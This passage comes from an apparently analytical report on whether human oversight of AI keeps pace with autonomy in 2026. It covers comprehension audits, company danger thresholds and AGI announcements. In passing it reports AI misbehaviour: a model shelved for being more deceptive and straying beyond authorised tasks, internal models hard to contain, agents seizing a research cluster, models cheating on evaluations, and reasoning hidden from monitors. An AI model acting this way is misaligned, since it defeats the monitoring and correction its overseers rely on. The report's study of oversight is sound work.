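None of these tests would reveal that a company's researchers no longer understood their own work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Anthropic's figure that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person can do this without being able to explain the result.

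Data on open-source AI projects suggest that reviewers are paying less attention to each line. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors who showed signs of using AI roughly tripled the code they submitted. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for others. Very roughly, reviewers wrote as many comments on AI-assisted work as they used to, but spread them over three times as much code. Some of that code may be wordy and need fewer comments per line, so this evidence is only suggestive.

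The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would resemble a thesis defence. After studying the code and records of an experiment, for example, auditors would call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, code and process, at least one of them would have to show a thorough understanding. They would only need to be familiar with the results, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly.

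A failed audit would pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases inside the company, until the people responsible understood the work. Repeated failures would suspend a team's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. Development could then go no faster than people could follow it. A company could still use as much AI as it liked, provided its staff understood the work.

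Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share f of the company's work would fail and auditors pick n pieces at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so a company whose agents doubled their output would not need twice as many to detect a general loss of understanding. Passing all 17 audits would still offer limited reassurance, because the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, and a single misunderstood change could cause serious harm.

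The proposal has practical difficulties, most of which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has tried it at a leading AI company, and the marking criteria are untested. Staff could cram for the meeting, so they would get little notice. Few auditors have the expertise, and those who do may depend on the companies for access or income. A company that fears falling behind its competitors has a reason to weaken the standard, unless the same rule binds every company.

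Some developers would dispute the premise and have AI systems review the work instead. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. Human understanding doesn't guarantee adequate review either, because people who can explain a design may still miss a fault in it. Companies would therefore still need to test the model and its monitors.

### Which measures can show a trend

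Researchers can tell whether human control is keeping pace with AI autonomy only by repeating the same measurements over time. They have repeated few measurements of control in a form that allows comparison.

| Measure | Public results so far | Can it show a trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Models' control over their written reasoning | Three successive OpenAI models on the same test | Yes, and it is worsening |
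| How much reasoning reveals to a monitor | Sol and Astra on the same tests | A short comparison, also worsening |
| Written evaluation awareness | Pairs of OpenAI models | Partly, but it misses unwritten awareness |
| Alignment test scores | Usually two or more models on a new set of tests | Only between those models |
| Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | October 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly, because it is a judgement with few grades |
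| Human review of AI-assisted code | Open-source projects and one software company | Yes, but not for leading AI companies |
| Staff understanding of AI-written work | None | No |

Developers have good reason to change alignment tests, because a test loses value once models have trained on it or learned to recognise it. They could still keep results comparable by also running each new test on the previous model, as OpenAI did with Sol. When OpenAI updated some of its tests less than three weeks after Astra's launch, it published Astra's results on the new versions, so the next model can be compared with Astra.

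Repeated assessments of whole companies could provide another series of measurements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considers periodic assessments like this much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale, because a company may use a model internally long before then. Comparing the pilot with a second assessment of the same companies, with similar access, would begin to show whether their control was improving.

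## Model releases and declared danger thresholds

Until outside assessments of whole companies become routine, outsiders learn about a new model mainly when its developer releases it. A release shows that by that date the company had a model it was willing to sell. It does not show when the company finished the model or whether it is holding back a stronger one. Much less often, a company declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance in the company's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. These declarations are usually more informative than releases.

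### The pace of releases

On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As a coding agent, the model did about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

Google released four models in seven weeks, but pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so it was almost certainly developing several of them at once. A company can also turn one round of pre-training into several products, such as a strong, expensive model and a cheaper one for routine work. The four releases therefore do not amount to four generations of progress. Developers also have a reason to release a model sooner when rivals have just released better ones. A burst of releases is likely in a competitive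 market whether or not oversight is keeping up, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The pace of releases affects how much outside checking each model gets. Suppose a group of testers needs three weeks to examine a model properly. Four models would take 12 weeks, so if all four appear within seven weeks, the group must skip some or test them less thoroughly. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

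### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use models internally before releasing them, and some never go on sale. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report came out on 14 August and described the company as of 15 July. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so an internal model can be in use for months before the public hears of it. The main exception is that Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of judging that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

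Brinsa points out that METR could avoid relying on release dates because it knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic staff. If companies published those dates, outsiders could measure the lag between internal availability and public release, which matters more the faster models improve.

A decision not to release a model can also be informative. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

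OpenAI gave up a planned release after tests found that the model behaved worse than the company was willing to accept. The model's behavior is a bad sign for alignment, but it is a better sign for control that the tests found the problem and the company acted on it. A release record with no shelved models could mean either that a company's models are excellent or that its tests are too easy.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A later pass on a company's tests means less if outsiders do not know how many attempts came before it. If a badly aligned model has a 20% chance of passing and the company tries five such models, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, assuming the results are independent. Companies could publish how many candidates failed and what they changed afterwards. Shelving a release does not in itself stop staff from using the model.

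That problem is central to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), which reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

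"Many employees" could mean dozens or hundreds, and outsiders cannot see the tests. But employees have little to gain from telling a reporter that their company's best product is unsafe, especially while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Reports like this should be much more common when control is weak, so they are stronger evidence of an oversight gap than any number of releases.

### Three thresholds for automated research

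A company that sets a threshold in advance has less room to decide afterwards that a worrying result was acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set one for AI that speeds up AI research.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

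Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A year at double the rate would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would now expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Suppose a company's scores rose by 10 points a year, then by 19 after training methods improved, and then by 30 once AI began doing much of the research. Progress is now three times the original rate but only 1.6 times the best rate people achieved themselves, so the company has not met the threshold.

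OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign could be either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

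The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from full automation. It gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration.

| Company | Acceleration | Automation | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline rate, observed or expected | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A list of security, logging and alignment work, reported publicly |
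| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical level | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Substantially faster than 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | A model could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection of the model's weights and a reviewed safety case before release |

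A fivefold threshold is much harder to reach than a twofold one. By Cotra's method, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour about six to nine times to double the pace of progress, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. A fivefold speed-up would take roughly 50 to 80 times. A company using OpenAI's fivefold threshold could therefore automate much of its research before reaching it.

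*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint. It also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line, and has not defined a "generational improvement" or "several months". In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

On paper, OpenAI's threshold has the stricter consequence. It requires a halt until safeguards that OpenAI itself specifies are in place. Anthropic's policy had a comparable trigger until February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to stop training beyond a certain level unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

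Anthropic still promises to delay development when it clearly leads all its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Otherwise, crossing the threshold commits it to keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It must also pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. This would address part of the oversight gap, but AI would do much of the checking.

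Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for autonomy as such. Anthropic had a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt, but replaced it with a "checkpoint" in 2024 because it decided that these abilities did not yet call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three, keeping a threshold for self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research.

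### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It doubted the staff survey and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

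METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the risk report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had reached a reasonable answer without showing why it was right, and readers could not have learned this from the risk rating. METR also updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

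Meanwhile, Anthropic made substantive changes to the threshold's wording in April and again in July. The July changes specified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows. If discoveries became so hard to make that progress without AI would halve, and AI brought it back to the old rate, AI would have doubled progress compared with what people could do alone. Under the July wording, this does not count. Anthropic's reasoning is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives little reason to expect.

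The reasoning is sound for forecasting the pace of AI, but less so for judging oversight. In this example, AI would be doing much of the research and people would have to check its work, even though progress looked normal from outside. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to be useful. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor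 of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version's "less than 2" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. If the error in such an estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the true value would have a 46% chance of being above 2. The chance would be lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. Either way, a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic's own staff did.

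METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Her view is compatible with the researchers' view about July because she relied on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled by October.

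### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic was also revising the documents it had to file before selling shares, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

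The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who relied on those pages would have missed an important safety statement.

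Declaring a threshold on the basis of expectations lets a developer introduce safeguards earlier. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the models, and by then those models may be helping to build the next ones. Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". If it had waited for those indicators, its safeguards would have come later.

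But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing evidence that included forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. If progress slows, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was poor or the new safeguards contributed to the slowdown.

It is also unclear how much the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Under its policy, the company must get a full external review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. But the policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold.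 Since the declaration rests on future models, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 qualifies, the company could argue that no such model exists yet. It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI's first Critical rating concerned hacking and had quicker consequences. On 7 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in its coming model, Astra, and was pausing some work on it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes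 expert-led tests in which Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement. That can be consistent with the 2025 framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But a Critical rating does not by itself stop OpenAI from releasing a model, though the name might suggest it would. Whether the rating made the public safer depends on the safeguards, which the rating does not measure.

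The threshold matters for keeping control of AI as well as for preventing crime. OpenAI warned in 2025 that even a model at the lower High level for hacking might, if it could also act alone for long periods, get around the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it. The company could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. Something close to this happened during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, although OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A threshold that requires attacks on many well-protected systems can be reached too late to warn of an agent that only needs to defeat its own developer's defences.

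### What a declaration is worth

Declaring that a model has crossed a danger threshold can bring a company extra duties, delay a product and attract regulators, so a company is unlikely to do it without cause. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported test results consistent with OpenAI's rating, which makes that declaration more credible.

Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking hurts a company less than it first appears, because the warning also advertises the model's ability. OpenAI presented Astra as the likely onset of AGI in the same week, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to mention every serious risk, since leaving one out can lead to lawsuits.

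The absence of a declaration is much weaker evidence than a declaration. The wording of Anthropic's August report shows that a company can be very close to a threshold, and perhaps past it, without declaring anything.

The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes halting development when an independent evaluator finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This would stop companies from certifying themselves, and the threshold would be hard to reword quietly. If the horizon was about 40 hours this autumn and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two months of full-time work in roughly 11 months. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator would have to settle how to count cheating before using the time horizon to decide whether a company must stop.

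## Announcements that AGI has arrived

Two days after OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might mark the arrival of AGI. Unlike a danger threshold, which has a written definition, AGI has several definitions, and people have announced its arrival under different ones since 2023.

### What OpenAI said on 3 September 2026

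Brockman's claim varied in strength during a single briefing. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he was asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI and answered "I think it might be about this model", then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a firmer version, "I think we're there", although he left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

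OpenAI was more careful in writing, calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" on its launch page. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI. Franzen, however, says the company itself believes Astra probably marks the start of AGI.

OpenAI's evidence was a set of benchmark scores. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed to measure how far AI still is from AGI.

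### One benchmark, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which operates the benchmark, ran Astra with two harnesses (also called scaffolds). With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run.

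| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares Astra's 62.7% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so Astra had improved greatly even before the adapter added more than 35 points. But a harness can also greatly raise a score without producing AGI. Franzen reports that in August Nvidia reached 100% on the benchmark's public games with its own system built around a model.

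Letting a model remember its own reasoning between moves seems fair, since people do the same, but it may make the model harder to supervise. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as "opaque", so outside testers probably had less of it to read in the highest-scoring runs.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By energy, the comparison favours people. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses less than a cent's worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, whereas Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. (That price also covers hardware and OpenAI's margin, so the true energy gap is smaller.)

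The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Lukas Donkers, one of the foundation's game developers, had already said before the launch, in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that solving the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not while the benchmark stood unsolved. On this view, a low score is much stronger evidence against AGI than a high score is for it.

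Other researchers were impressed but mostly unconvinced. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that Astra was probably a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he expects "loads of problems" on open-ended tasks and complains that enthusiasts got early access while sceptics did not. His prediction is consistent with METR's later finding that models remain weaker at judgment than at checkable work, and with Epoch AI's finding that even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of its standard for employees.

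Broader rankings differed on whether Astra was even the best model available. Epoch AI's index put it first, at 169 points, but Artificial Analysis gave it 61, level with Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also trailed several Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Anthropic, Google and Meta announced model updates that week.

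### Earlier claims

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. The paper used a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had signed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. It argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early AGI, though an incomplete one because it planned poorly and could not learn from experience. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they did not have that version of the model. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in the magazine Noema, arguing that AGI was "already here" because language models could handle so many subjects and kinds of task. Neither claim settled the matter, and companies continued to describe AGI as a future goal.

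The economist Tyler Cowen declared OpenAI's o3 to be AGI in April 2025. He gave no formal definition, but invited readers to ask the model questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He also thought people would need a long time to learn to use it well. In December 2025, Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced what it called the first "AGI-capable" model. To meet the company's definition, a system had to learn new skills by itself, safely, and with no more energy than a person would need.

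The claims came faster in 2026. In January the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which has a stake in OpenAI, defined AGI as the ability to figure things out and said it had arrived. In February four academics at the University of California, San Diego argued in Nature that current models already had general intelligence, by which they meant human-like breadth with reasonable depth, not perfection or mastery of everything people can do. In March an interviewer defined AGI as AI that could build a billion-dollar company, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said it had been achieved. But he put the chance of such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

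Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July that AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

People have applied the term "AGI" to very different systems. METR estimated that GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person 3.5 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The second figure is nearly 700 times the first, although METR measured them on different tasks. Readers can learn very little about what a system can do from an announcement of AGI that doesn't define the term.

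### How the verdict on Astra depends on the definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but does not specify whether physical work counts. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the economic value of all work, and an AI system outperforms people at 80% of desk work but can do no physical work. The system would outperform people at most work if only desk work counts (80%), but not if physical work counts too (48%).

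OpenAI has a test related to this definition, GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. EconoTimes points out that the company gave no GDPval score when it announced Astra. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which Constantin cites in reporting Brockman's claim. The looser definition doesn't include autonomy or work.

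Google DeepMind researchers avoided a single line in *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. They graded general systems by their performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile
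- Superhuman: better than everyone

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT at its first level, "emerging AGI", so Astra is at least at that level. The paper suggests that the second level comes closest to what many people meant by AGI. It has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI to AI acting as an agent. It treats autonomy as a choice about how people use a system. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it.

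*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes a numerical score for measuring it. The score covers ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories because they did not keep learning from experience. A model with the same gap and full marks everywhere else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can overstate a system's ability, since one missing ability can limit all the others.

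DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis set different standards for AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the best scientists. He has suggested training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Astra helped improve a known result about gaps between prime numbers, which is different from inventing a new theory of gravity.

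| Definition | Does it include autonomy? | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | Not shown |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | No | Yes, in Brockman's opinion |
| *Levels of AGI*, emerging | On a separate scale | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, competent | On a separate scale | Arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No, if it still cannot store lasting memories |
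| Legg's minimal AGI | Only in the word "agent" | Arguable |
| Hassabis's test | No | Not shown |
| ARC Prize | No | ARC Prize does not claim so |

No definition in the table includes a measure of control, so a system could meet all of them and still be easy to stop and correct, or fail most of them and be out of control.

### The contract that used to depend on AGI

For years OpenAI had a direct financial interest in what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the relevant terms from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, so the two companies needed a firmer definition than the charter's. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when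 OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. That definition measures commercial success, so a very capable system sold at a low price could fail to meet it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would continue sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. The rate was 20%, according to a source quoted in Quartz (2026). An earlier declaration would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as a better test.

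That interest ended on 27 April 2026. Under the amended agreement, published by Microsoft (2026), the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Quartz conclude that the payments no longer depend on AGI. Brockman similarly said at the Astra briefing that the term had no contractual trigger.

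The change affects how strong an announcement is as evidence. Before April, a panel would have reviewed a formal declaration, and a failed one would have been embarrassing. Brockman's remark in September had no such review and changed no payments, but he also no longer had a contractual reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make the claim. It was launching a product that day, and many customers and investors would rather back the company that reached AGI first. Ambitious researchers may also want to work there. The effect on regulators is harder to predict, because a company that says it has built AGI may gain influence or attract stricter rules. No regulator had to rule on the claim in September. Brockman said the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin notes that the review is voluntary and explicitly not an approval. The European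 Commission can start its own evaluations only once a model is on the market.

### Marketing or inside knowledge

Siegler, a technology writer, thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman used it as one. The timing supports him, as does the fact that Astra didn't have to pass any test before Brockman spoke. Siegler also thinks such announcements could feed a growing public backlash against AI.

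The argument for taking insiders seriously is that they see results months before anyone else. In July, Altman said he was perhaps too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release. Two months later, Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 surprised even the benchmark's creator, so Altman's remark may have been more than salesmanship. At the launch, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said that Astra had improved on Sol by more than Sol had on its predecessors in the tests the company monitors during pre-training, though outsiders cannot check that comparison.

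Insiders disagree, however. Three days after Brockman said "we're there", *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The executives may have been using a stricter definition than Brockman. Their claim about an unreleased system should also be treated differently from a claim about Astra, because outsiders could soon test Astra.

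A company's inside knowledge makes its announcement of AGI better evidence of what its AI can do, but not much better evidence of how well that AI is overseen. A company would have reason to announce AGI whether its oversight was excellent or very poor, so the likelihood ratio for the oversight gap is close to 1.

At the same briefing, OpenAI made a more relevant disclosure, that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from earlier models. Siegler considers this arguably far more important than the AGI claim because it is a step towards recursive self-improvement. It also matters for control, since the older models may share the new one's blind spots. The disclosure would be much more informative if OpenAI said which decisions it left to those models and how often people checked them.

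Anyone waiting for an AGI announcement would also have missed the clearest failure of control in 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved Sol, which Altman placed only near the AGI threshold, and it ended more than seven weeks before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.
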